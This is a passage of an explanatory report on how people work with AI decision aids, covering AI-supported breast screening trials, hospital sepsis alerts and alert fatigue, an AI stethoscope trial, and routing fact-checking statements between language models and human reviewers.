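Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime, so her treatment is unnecessary. Doctors cannot tell from a single case whether this has happened, so researchers look at the types of cancer that screening finds, especially ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Only some cases of DCIS become invasive.

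PRAIM found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and DCIS made up 0.6 of that increase. AITIC's AI workflow found 35% more in situ cancers and 10% more invasive ones. MASAI gives less cause for concern, since 53 of its 76 extra cancers were invasive. High-grade cancers, the kind most likely to progress, accounted for about half of its increase in in situ cancers, and the lowest grade did not increase. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, concludes that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. However, a slow-growing cancer that would never have troubled the woman may also be small and confined to the breast.

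MASAI's totals put a rough limit on the benefit seen so far. Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, counting both cancers found at screening and interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so the difference of 65 consists mostly of cancers that, without AI, would have stayed hidden for at least the length of the follow-up, though chance may account for some of it. Interval cancers fell by 11, but they should have fallen by about 76 if all 76 extra cancers found at screening would otherwise have surfaced between rounds.

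A cancer that stays undetected for two years can still be harmful. Ordinary screening might have found many of the 65 in the next round, when they would have been larger. If so, women who had AI-supported screening should have fewer cancers in later rounds than women who didn't. If the excess never shrinks, overdiagnosis becomes the more likely explanation.

### When readers get used to the tool

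PRAIM's radiologists were still learning to use the software, and Eisemann and colleagues warn that the radiologists' behaviour may change. Across both groups, about one in 5,800 mammograms that the software rated normal contained a cancer that radiologists found. The average radiologist read about 4,400 such mammograms in 20 months, so would have seen fewer than one of these cancers. It is hard to see how anyone could keep searching carefully when cancers appear so rarely.

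AITIC's radiologists had more experience with AI, because Córdoba had used it in routine screening since March 2021, a year before the trial began. The extra cancers they found are therefore unlikely to be due to the novelty of using AI. But that year may also have made them less practised at reading without it. If so, double reading would have looked worse in the trial than it used to be, and the trial would exaggerate the gain from AI.

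The software also changes, and PRAIM's models went through three updates during the study. In Norwegian data, a newer version of Transpara gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the version used in MASAI and AITIC. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers. A British study of Google's system, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found that the threshold needed resetting when the system ran on live cases at 12 sites, because those cases differed from the earlier data.

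So far, evidence from routine use is better for AI than it was for CAD. In Denmark's national programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Many Swedish regions have also begun using AI. But in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, points out that MASAI tested one AI system on one type of machine in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. A programme with less experienced staff may not get the same results.

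Using AI to reduce the number of mammograms radiologists read may save less time than hoped. A Norwegian study found that halving the reading of screening mammograms would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because they spend much of the day on other work, such as examining women with symptoms.

England began a larger trial, EDITH, in November 2026. The £10 million trial will run for three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warns that it won't remove the immediate need for more radiologists. 张 (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, reports that nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites are expected to take part, and that at least one radiologist will read every mammogram. EDITH may therefore show whether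 British programmes can do without the second reader, but it won't test screening without any radiologist.

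## Hospital alerts that clinicians ignore

Most hospital alerts reach a nurse or doctor who is busy with something else, unlike a radiologist who has set aside time to read a mammogram. Even a correct alert helps only if that person stops and acts on it. In 2023, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from a widely used sepsis model, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

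In sepsis, the body reacts to an infection so severely that it damages its own organs. Prompt fluids and antibiotics save lives, but the early symptoms are vague and doctors miss many cases. Hospitals therefore use software that monitors every patient's record for signs of sepsis.

### From patient record to alert

The Epic Sepsis Model comes with the electronic record system that the US company Epic Systems sells to hospitals. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) describe the current version in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Every 15 minutes, the model calculates a score from 0 to 100 from the data in each patient's record. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 40 doesn't mean a 40% chance of sepsis. When the score passes a threshold chosen by the hospital, an alert prompts a clinician to consider treatment.

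Some of the data in the record come from clinicians' own decisions. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and perhaps antibiotics, and the original version of the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Its score could therefore rise because the doctor already suspected sepsis, in which case the doctor would learn nothing new from the alert.

University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test of the tool on 77,000 adults in the university's hospitals. The researchers compared patients who developed sepsis with patients who didn't, and calculated how often the patient with sepsis had the higher score. Guessing would give 50%. The model reached 87% using scores from the whole hospital stay, 62% using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% using only scores from before the first order for a blood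 culture. As an early warning, it was barely better than guessing, although a study that used all the scores would have rated it highly.

### Patients examined per true case

Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan had already tested the original model in 2021, on 38,455 hospital stays. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them (7%). The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) and caught 843 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

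Even that figure overstates the alerts' usefulness, because doctors had given most of the 843 patients timely antibiotics. Only 183 patients had sepsis, triggered an alert and had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to examine 38 flagged patients to find each one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

Epic had reported much better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considers too imprecise to help a hospital or its patients.

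Hospital Pharmacy Europe reports a far higher figure from the same study, 109 patients examined per case of sepsis. Counting each flagged patient once gives eight, so the higher figure must use a different count. When a model recalculates a patient's score every 15 minutes, the score can cross the alert threshold dozens of times during one stay. The count also depends on how soon after an alert sepsis must develop for the alert to be considered correct.

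A newer study of the second version of Epic's sepsis model shows how much the method of counting matters. Epic released this version in 2022, using a different type of model that each hospital can retrain on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The study set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

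| False and true flags together, per true case | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged, each counted once | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| High scores, if sepsis must follow within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| High scores, if sepsis must follow within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

The first row applies if the hospital adds each flagged patient to a watch list once. The other rows are closer to the workload of a nurse who has to respond every time the score is high.

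The second version is clearly better than the first, which would have flagged between 7 and 14 patients per true case on the same visits. The second version also depends much less on doctors' suspicions. Its accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test (a blood test used to assess sepsis). In the cases it caught, its score typically passed the threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site.

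These results leave out some of the patients who became ill fastest. The model isn't reliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at each site. The alerts were also live, so they may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to define sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original version, while 95 used the new one.

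### TREWS: alerts that clinicians answered

By contrast, clinicians responded to most alerts from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS raised 31,591 alerts during 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, usually within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. The system identified 82% of sepsis cases.

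TREWS had a higher share of correct alerts partly because it waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before interrupting anyone, a change clinicians had asked for. A hospital that copies this rule will probably get fewer false alarms but later warnings. The 38% is not directly comparable with the original Epic model's 12%. TREWS clinicians judged each case after seeing the alert, which may have swayed them, whereas the Michigan researchers applied fixed criteria to the records.

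TREWS became well known mainly for the finding that patients with sepsis were less likely to die when clinicians promptly confirmed its alerts. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes the analysis, which covered 6,877 patients whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics.

This comparison doesn't show that prompt confirmation saved patients. Suppose 500 of the flagged patients are on quiet wards, where 10% die, and 500 are on crowded wards, where 20% die. Staff promptly confirm 80% of alerts on the quiet wards and 40% on the crowded ones, and prompt confirmation doesn't affect survival. Of the 600 patients with prompt confirmation, 80 die (13%). Of the other 400, 70 die (18%). Prompt confirmation appears to save lives only because it is more common on the wards where fewer patients die anyway.

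Unusual cases could have the same effect, since a doctor may hesitate over a patient with several illnesses who is also harder to treat. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the records, but the records rarely include how busy the ward was or how puzzled the doctor felt. All the patients compared had alerts, so even if faster confirmation did help, a hospital couldn't tell from the comparison how many more patients would have died without TREWS.

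### Randomised trials of sepsis alerts

Most of the other evidence has similar weaknesses. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis, found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts, but only one of its 22 studies was randomised. Before-and-after comparisons can produce implausibly large effects. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* reports that 1.21% of inpatients died after one health system switched on Epic's alerts, compared with the 1.82% expected from earlier data. Sepsis accounts for about a third of US hospital deaths, so the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all sepsis deaths to reduce deaths from all causes by a third.

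The strongest randomised evidence comes from SCREEN, a trial in five Saudi hospitals that Arabi and colleagues published in 2025. The software used a simple rule rather than machine learning, raising an alert when a patient had at least two of three warning signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and the bedside nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge it.

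At first, the software ran silently on all the wards. Every two or three months, another randomly chosen group of wards started to see the alerts. This design, called a stepped wedge, lets a hospital introduce alerts everywhere and still compare patients with and without them. However, the patients with alerts arrive later on average, and in this trial the later period included more of the COVID-19 pandemic.

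Critical Care Reviews gives the results for 60,055 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 3.2% with alerts and 3.1% without. After the researchers adjusted for ward and period, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%), or about one death fewer for every 206 patients screened. The adjustment was needed because patients with alerts were more than twice as likely to have COVID-19 (11.8% against 5.2%), and a stepped-wedge trial has to account for such changes over time. But the whole estimated benefit depends on how well the statistical model separated the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic.

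The adjusted results also include some harm. Patients on wards with alerts had higher odds of an emergency resuscitation call, of needing dialysis or similar treatment, and of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often takes hold after antibiotics. Greater use of antibiotics for suspected sepsis could explain the infections.

Nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of flagged patients and doctors for 72%. But only 14% of these patients had a lactate test within 12 hours, compared with 10% of those flagged by the silent software. Most doctors who acknowledged an alert therefore didn't follow it with that test. Some will have looked at the patient and decided the test wasn't needed, while others may have clicked just to dismiss the message, and the acknowledgement rate doesn't show how many did each.

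*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* summarises a smaller randomised trial of a machine-learning alert in a Thai hospital. Among patients with sepsis, the share who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60% to 68%. The median wait fell only from 50 to 46 minutes, probably because the hospital was already quick.

### TRICORDER: a tool that detects and doctors who don't use it

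Sepsis alerts appear on the screen automatically, but an AI stethoscope works only if the doctor uses it. It records heart sounds and an electrocardiogram for 15 seconds, and three algorithms then check the recordings for signs of a weakly pumping heart, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm) or a faulty valve.

AI can detect disease that doctors miss. Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* describes a study of 357 patients in which an AI stethoscope picked up 92% of cases of audible valve disease, compared with 46% for an ordinary stethoscope. But only 13 patients had the condition, so the AI stethoscope found 12 cases and the ordinary one found six. Trained study coordinators, not the patients' own doctors, used the AI device.

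Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 96 British general practices to receive AI stethoscopes and training, and 109 to continue as usual. After a year, the stethoscopes had made no detectable difference to heart failure diagnosis. Practices that received them diagnosed it at 0.94 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02).

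Clinicians hardly used the AI stethoscopes. The 972 with access recorded 12,725 examinations in a year, about 13 each. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) reports that 70% of the practices had stopped using the device or rarely used it after 12 months. The researchers attribute this to extra steps in the consultation and poor links with the practices' record systems. False alarms may also have discouraged use, because two thirds of the patients whom the device flagged for heart failure did not have it.

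The researchers also compared patients examined with the device to similar patients who weren't. Those examined were about twice as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure and at least three times as likely to be diagnosed with atrial fibrillation. In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Medcalf presents this as a sign that the device performed well and that low uptake limited its effect.

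The second comparison is much weaker because the researchers randomised practices rather than patients. Doctors chose when to use the stethoscope, presumably on patients who worried them. Matching can pair two breathless 70-year-olds with similar records, but it can't account for a doctor's hunch that one of them has heart failure. The original Epic model had a similar problem, since its high scores partly reflected what doctors already suspected.

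The randomised result gives a reason to doubt that the device doubled diagnoses. Its confidence interval allows for at most about 2% more heart failure diagnoses overall. If each examination doubled the chance of a diagnosis, the examined patients could have accounted for only about 2% of the diagnoses doctors would have made anyway. These patients made up nearly 2% of those registered, but they had symptoms such as breathlessness and swollen legs, so their share of heart failure cases should have been considerably larger. Some of the doubling probably reflects which patients doctors chose to examine.

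The comparison of all the practices is the relevant one for a health service deciding whether to buy the stethoscopes, because it includes doctors who leave them unused. This comparison can't rule out a benefit for doctors who use the device regularly. A trial that randomised individual patients with symptoms to an examination with or without the AI could test for that benefit directly.

### Alert fatigue

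Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alerts after receiving too many, especially if most of them are wrong. Radiologists who gave an AI's estimates too little weight had at least considered them, whereas a nurse with alert fatigue may close an alert without reading it.

Clinicians can have good reason to ignore alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues judged every high score separately at three Boston-area hospitals, they found 24 false alerts for each true one. If each check takes five minutes, a nurse spends about two hours checking alerts to find one patient who will develop sepsis, and may already have been worried about that patient. The nurse could spend that time with patients who are certainly ill.

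But dismissing alerts can also become a habit, as with the content moderators described earlier. A nurse might dismiss an alert about a fast pulse because the patient has just come back from surgery, which is information the model may lack. If the nurse instead dismisses it because the last 20 alerts were wrong, he or she is treating all alerts alike, and will also dismiss the alert for the next patient who really has sepsis.

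A low response rate doesn't show whether staff are judging each alert or ignoring most of them out of habit. Suppose 12 of every 100 alerts are right, as with the original Epic model in Michigan, and staff respond to 13. Those 13 could include all 12 true cases if staff choose well, but only about one or two if they choose at random. To tell the difference, a hospital has to compare how often staff responded to alerts for patients who turned out to have sepsis with how often they responded to the other alerts. If the hospital upgrades to a model whose alerts are right twice as often and staff still ignore them at the same rate, habit is a likely explanation.

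The habit of ignoring alerts may be hard to reverse, since a clinician who never opens them can't find out that they have improved. In AMA's coverage of TREWS, a doctor attributes the high response rate to the trust clinicians built up in the alerts. The studies don't show how to regain that trust after a poor model has lost it.

### Fewer alerts, or different people to answer them

Raising the threshold is the most obvious remedy, but it makes a hospital miss more cases and delays some true alerts, because a rising score takes longer to reach a higher threshold. No single threshold suits every hospital. To catch 60% of cases, Wong and colleagues had to set it at 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory. A threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, would have missed more than 40% of cases in Michigan and produced extra false alarms at Emory.

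Hospitals can also suppress repeats, for example by muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues calculated that this would greatly reduce the number of alerts, though most of those remaining would still be wrong. A more serious drawback is that, in Tuttle and colleagues' data, muting made the model worse at picking out patients who would develop sepsis in the next eight hours. Its score on the measure described earlier fell from 62% to 53%, which is close to guessing.

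A patient might arrive at eight in the morning with a high score, and a nurse might check and find no sepsis. If the patient deteriorates at noon, the software won't send another alert until four. This could happen often, because alerts were most frequent in the first two hours after arrival, and 72% of sepsis cases began within the first 12. The calculation slightly undervalues muting because it doesn't count the benefit of a first alert that leads a nurse to watch the patient more closely. Tuttle's team also used a version of the model that the hospitals hadn't retrained on their own patients. A hospital could allow a second alert if the score rises sharply, but neither study tested this.

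Another approach is to send the alert to someone with time to deal with it. In a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, also summarised in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the software put a warning in the record and notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 under standard care, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The control group had neither the warning nor the pharmacist, so the trial can't separate the pharmacist's effect from the warning's.

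The evidence for alerts to nurses is weaker. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* describes an emergency department where deaths among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points after the hospital introduced an alert for nurses, but that is a before-and-after comparison. Other hospitals bypass ward staff. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues in which a high score for general deterioration, not just sepsis, automatically triggered a call to the hospital's rapid response team. The team went out more often and fewer inpatients died, but this association doesn't prove that the calls prevented deaths.

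None of these arrangements makes the model more accurate. If four to eight flagged patients need checking for each case of sepsis, a response team still has to check that many in place of the ward staff. But the hospital can count those visits in advance and employ enough people to make them, which is difficult when the checks are interruptions spread across every nurse's shift.

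## Fact-checking: which statements the model decides and which go to people

A fact-checking organisation can use selective automation, letting a model decide the statements where the model's confidence is high and paying people to check the rest. Spain's AITIC trial used a form of this, with software clearing nearly two thirds of the mammograms. Fact-checking is easier to experiment with than screening, because researchers can take thousands of statements they already know to be true or false and hire members of the public to check them online.

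The simplest rule is to give people every statement on which the model's confidence is below a threshold, regardless of how accurate the people are. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right about a football result and a 60% chance of being right about a chemical reaction. The reviewer follows football and would be right about the result 95% of the time, but can only guess at the chemistry. With a threshold of 70%, the model decides the football result and the reviewer decides the chemistry, but swapping them would make both decisions more likely to be right.

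Learning to defer is meant to avoid this mistake by sending each case to the model or the expert, whichever is more likely to be right. Montreuil's *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* describes it as training a model both to predict and to decide when to leave a case to an expert. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the approach to a 2018 paper by Madras and others, and credits Mozannar and Sontag with showing in 2020 how to train the predicting and deferring parts together.

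The method needs data that many organisations don't have. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, point out that the method can require a human prediction for every case, as well as correct answers that don't come from the same people. If one person at a newsroom checks every statement and the verdicts are recorded as the truth, the newsroom has the human predictions but no independent answers to compare them with. It therefore can't learn when that person tends to be wrong.

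Routing can also waste information. Suppose half of all statements that two politicians were born in the same year are true. The model knows one politician's birth year and the reviewer knows the other's. Whoever gets the statement has to guess and is right half the time, but if they combined what they know, they would always be right. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a similar mathematical example, in which routing is right half the time whoever decides, but a model that learns what the expert knows does better.

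### A person's accuracy at each score

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) uses a single measurement of how people respond to the model to work out who should judge each statement. The method starts with a calibrated score x, the probability that a statement is true, so 80% of the statements scored 0.8 are true. If the model decides alone, it calls a statement true when x is above 0.5 and false when x is below 0.5. Its chance of being right is therefore max(x, 1 − x), which is 80% at a score of either 0.8 or 0.2.

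V(x) is the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing a score of x and doing whatever research they like. The organisation should let the model decide statements where V(x) is lower than max(x, 1 − x) and send the rest to people. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 statements at each of two scores.

| | Score 0.95 | Score 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| True statements | 950 | 600 |
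| False statements | 50 | 400 |
| False statements that reviewers reject | 10 | 160 |
| True statements that reviewers wrongly reject | 100 | 100 |
| Reviewers' correct decisions | 860, so V(0.95) = 0.86 | 660, so V(0.6) = 0.66 |
| Model's correct decisions | 950 | 600 |

The reviewers wrongly reject 100 true statements at each score. They more than make up for this at 0.6, where they catch 160 false statements, but they can't at 0.95, where only 50 are false. The model alone would get 1,550 of the 2,000 statements right (77.5%), and reviewers who saw every score would get 1,520 right (76%). If the model decided the statements scored 0.95 and the reviewers decided those scored 0.6, they would get 1,610 right (80.5%).

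A perfectly rational reviewer would never do worse than the model, because they could accept its answer whenever their own evidence was weaker. Automating decisions would still save such a reviewer time, but it can improve accuracy only if reviewers misuse the model's score.

Agarwal and colleagues also use V to predict the accuracy of arrangements that nobody has tried. This assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Reviewers who see "70%" would then do equally well whether every statement in the pile has a score of 0.7 or half have 0.5 and half have 0.9. That is unlikely to be exactly true, because people may also find the statements scored 0.9 easier. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment to check their predictions.

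### Five policies compared

In the first experiment, in July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements. The statements came from a database of about 42,000 that annotators had written from Wikipedia, 65% of them true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access, scored the statements. To calibrate the scores, the researchers sorted them into 200 bins and replaced each one with the share of statements in its bin that were true. Participants saw the score and a link to a Google search, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance to win $20.

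People were right 73.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 73.3%, so on average it made almost no difference who decided, but it made a large difference for particular statements. At a score of 0.5, where the model can only guess, people were right 62% of the time. When the score was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they were less accurate than the model, although they could see its answer.

In September 2024, 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each of five policies. The percentages in the table cover all statements, including those the model decided.

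| Policy | Statements people decide | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure with automation | Scores from 0.33 to 0.69 | The exact score | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| No disclosure with automation | Scores from 0.40 to 0.67 | Only that 57% of these statements are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Full disclosure without automation | All | The exact score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
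| Stoplight | All | One of three probabilities: 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| No disclosure without automation | All | Only that 65% of all statements are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Both policies with automation achieved complementarity: they were more accurate than people alone (68.9%) and the model alone (73.3%). When people saw the score but decided everything themselves, they were a percentage point less accurate than the model alone, so that policy did not achieve complementarity.

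Once the model decided the confident cases, showing people its score on the others raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Between 0.33 and 0.69, people's accuracy hardly changes with the score, because a statement with a 45% chance of being true and one with a 60% chance both still need checking. The scores that would help people most are close to 0 or 1, and people no longer see those statements. Hiding the score also reduced the average time people spent per statement from 20 seconds to 16, counting automated statements as taking no time. This was partly because the model decided slightly more of the statements when the score was hidden. When people decided every statement and saw the score, they spent 45 seconds on each.

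The score is useful if an organisation wants a person to make every decision. It raised people's accuracy by about 3.5 points, and the three-level stoplight worked as well as the exact number. The score helped even though people made less effort when the answer looked certain, which is one argument for hiding scores. Participants in the first experiment spent about 40% less time on a statement when its score was 1 than when it was 0.5, but this made their own evidence only slightly worse, and the information in the score more than made up for it.

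The largest prediction error was 1.6 points, for people who saw no scores. They did better than predicted, probably because the statements GPT-4o was confident about were also somewhat easier for people.

Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether routing wasted information, as in the example of the birth years. They used a statistical formula to combine each participant's probability estimate with the model's score, and the combined estimates were right 75.3% of the time. The best routing policy was right 74.9% of the time, so it achieved nearly all the accuracy available from the two sets of answers.

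Statements may be harder to route in real fact-checking than in the study, which excluded those whose truth changes over time and used only politically neutral ones. A model that learned last year who the prime minister was may give a confident wrong answer after an election, and selective automation would publish it without anyone checking. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* describes this as a general weakness of learning to defer when conditions change, and proposes switching to a different routing policy when the system detects unfamiliar conditions.

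### Overconfidence

Participants relied too little on the model, mainly because they trusted their own judgment too much. They were wrong on 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave the model and their own evidence. A weight of 1 is correct if the two sources are independent, and 0.5 counts a source at half strength, as in the pneumonia example. Participants gave the model 0.8 and their own evidence 1.6. In the radiology experiment, which Agarwal and Moehring also worked on, doctors gave the AI only 0.26 and their own reading 0.87.

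Suppose that true and false statements are equally common and that the model gives a statement a score of 0.95, which means odds of 19 to 1 that it is true. A participant finds a web page that, judged correctly, multiplies the odds that the statement is false by 9. Together, the score and the page give odds of 19 to 9, a 68% chance that the statement is true. But the participant gives the model's score a weight of 0.8, which reduces the 19 to about 10.5, and their own evidence a weight of 1.6, which raises the 9 to about 34. They conclude that the statement has a 24% chance of being true and reject it.

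If the participant trusted the model fully, their estimate would rise only to 36%, and they would still reject the statement. If they instead weighed their own evidence correctly, their estimate would be 54% and they would accept it. The researchers found the same pattern across the experiment, calculating that correcting overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the neglect of the model would raise it by 0.1.

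They suggest that professionals such as radiologists know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. This is only a hypothesis, since the two experiments also differed in the task and the AI. Overconfidence may be hard to correct, because participants saw the right answer after every statement and remained overconfident after dozens of them.

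### What a stronger model leaves for people

V describes people, so researchers can combine it with a new model's scores to estimate the best policy without another experiment. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements.

| | GPT-4o, no internet | GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the score | 74.1% | 83.0% |
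| Best mix of automation and people | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that people decide | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewers would check 139 of every 1,000 statements and raise overall accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the model alone, according to the paper's unrounded figures. With GPT-4o, they would check 455 and raise it by 2.3 points. Most of the statements reviewers receive with GPT-5.6 Sol have scores near the edge of the range, where people are barely more accurate than the model.

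An organisation that kept people in charge of every decision would lose more accuracy than it did before. People who saw GPT-5.6 Sol's scores would be 3.4 points less accurate than the model alone, because they would be just as overconfident when overruling a better model.

These estimates assume that people would do as well on statements about which GPT-5.6 Sol is uncertain as they did in 2024 on statements to which GPT-4o gave the same score. They may do worse, since statements that remain uncertain after a strong model has searched the web could be obscure or ambiguous. Errors in the database also make the estimates less certain. The researchers examined 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the official answer and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that proportion held for all the model's apparent errors, its true error rate would be about 5% instead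 of 14%, and people would have even less to correct.

### Evidence without a verdict

A probability alone gives a reviewer nothing to check. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether people can get more from a model's research than from its score.

The researchers used 1,918 sentences from a Google chatbot's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. They treated the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as correct. Their model, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict. The model's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 20 out of 33 remaining runs rated a sentence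 accurate, the model's confidence was 61%.

The model was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Individual members of the public were right 75.1% of the time, and taking a majority vote among the five or six people who rated each sentence raised this to 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the same vote, which is also below the model.)

The researchers then gave people the 280 sentences on which the model's confidence was 62% or lower. On these, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. The roughly 30 additional correct answers raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so 89.3% is probably slightly too high. But every threshold in a fairly wide range improved on the model alone.

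This arrangement also limits how much people can improve accuracy. The model made about 236 errors, and only 111 of them were among the 280 sentences that people saw. The other 125 were in sentences the model decided confidently, so nobody could correct them, as with a filter in content moderation. Even if people had judged all 280 sentences correctly, overall accuracy could not have exceeded about 93.5%.

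Jain and colleagues next tested nine ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences. A separate group of about 70 participants tried each one, and a tenth group had no help. Individuals without help were right 67.3% of the time. Those who saw the model's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. No other kind of help produced a significant improvement. Participants who saw two opposing arguments from the model, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", were right 64.9% of the time, though the difference from no help could be due to chance.

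Verdicts failed because they did about as much harm as good. When the model was right, participants who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for those without help. Their overall accuracy was 69.8%, which implies that automation bias left them right only about 45% of the time when the model was wrong, compared with 61.5% without help. A verdict alone did not cause a statistically significant drop in accuracy when the model was wrong, but a verdict with either reasoning or a confidence level did.

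The model's verdicts are more dangerous when people review only the sentences on which its confidence is lowest. Someone who followed every verdict over the whole set would be right 87.7% of the time, but on the sentences people received, the verdict was wrong two times in five. Warning participants in these groups that the verdict could be incorrect did not prevent the problem.

Quotations can be useful even when the model draws the wrong conclusion from them. With evidence alone, participants' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model was right. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, against 61.5% for people without help, a difference that could be chance. The model had done some of the searching, but participants had to reach their own conclusion. Every kind of help, including evidence alone, made them slower.

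### When raters improve with practice

To measure the full effect on accuracy, the researchers repeated the evidence-only test with enough participants for a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, which raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%.

Some of the rise from 89.3% probably came from practice rather than from the evidence. That figure is from the first round of the study, when participants were new to the task, and the researchers opened the later test to everyone who had taken part before. The comparison between 67.3% and 73.3% is better evidence that the quotations helped, because those groups worked during the same period and did not overlap. A gain of six points on 280 sentences adds about 0.9 points on the full set.

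A third round supports this reading. By then, individuals without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%, and 74.1% of the uncertain ones. Sending the uncertain sentences to people gave an overall accuracy of 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence, so the benefit of the evidence had almost disappeared. Showing people everything, including the model's verdict and confidence, reduced their accuracy on the uncertain sentences to 70.0%.

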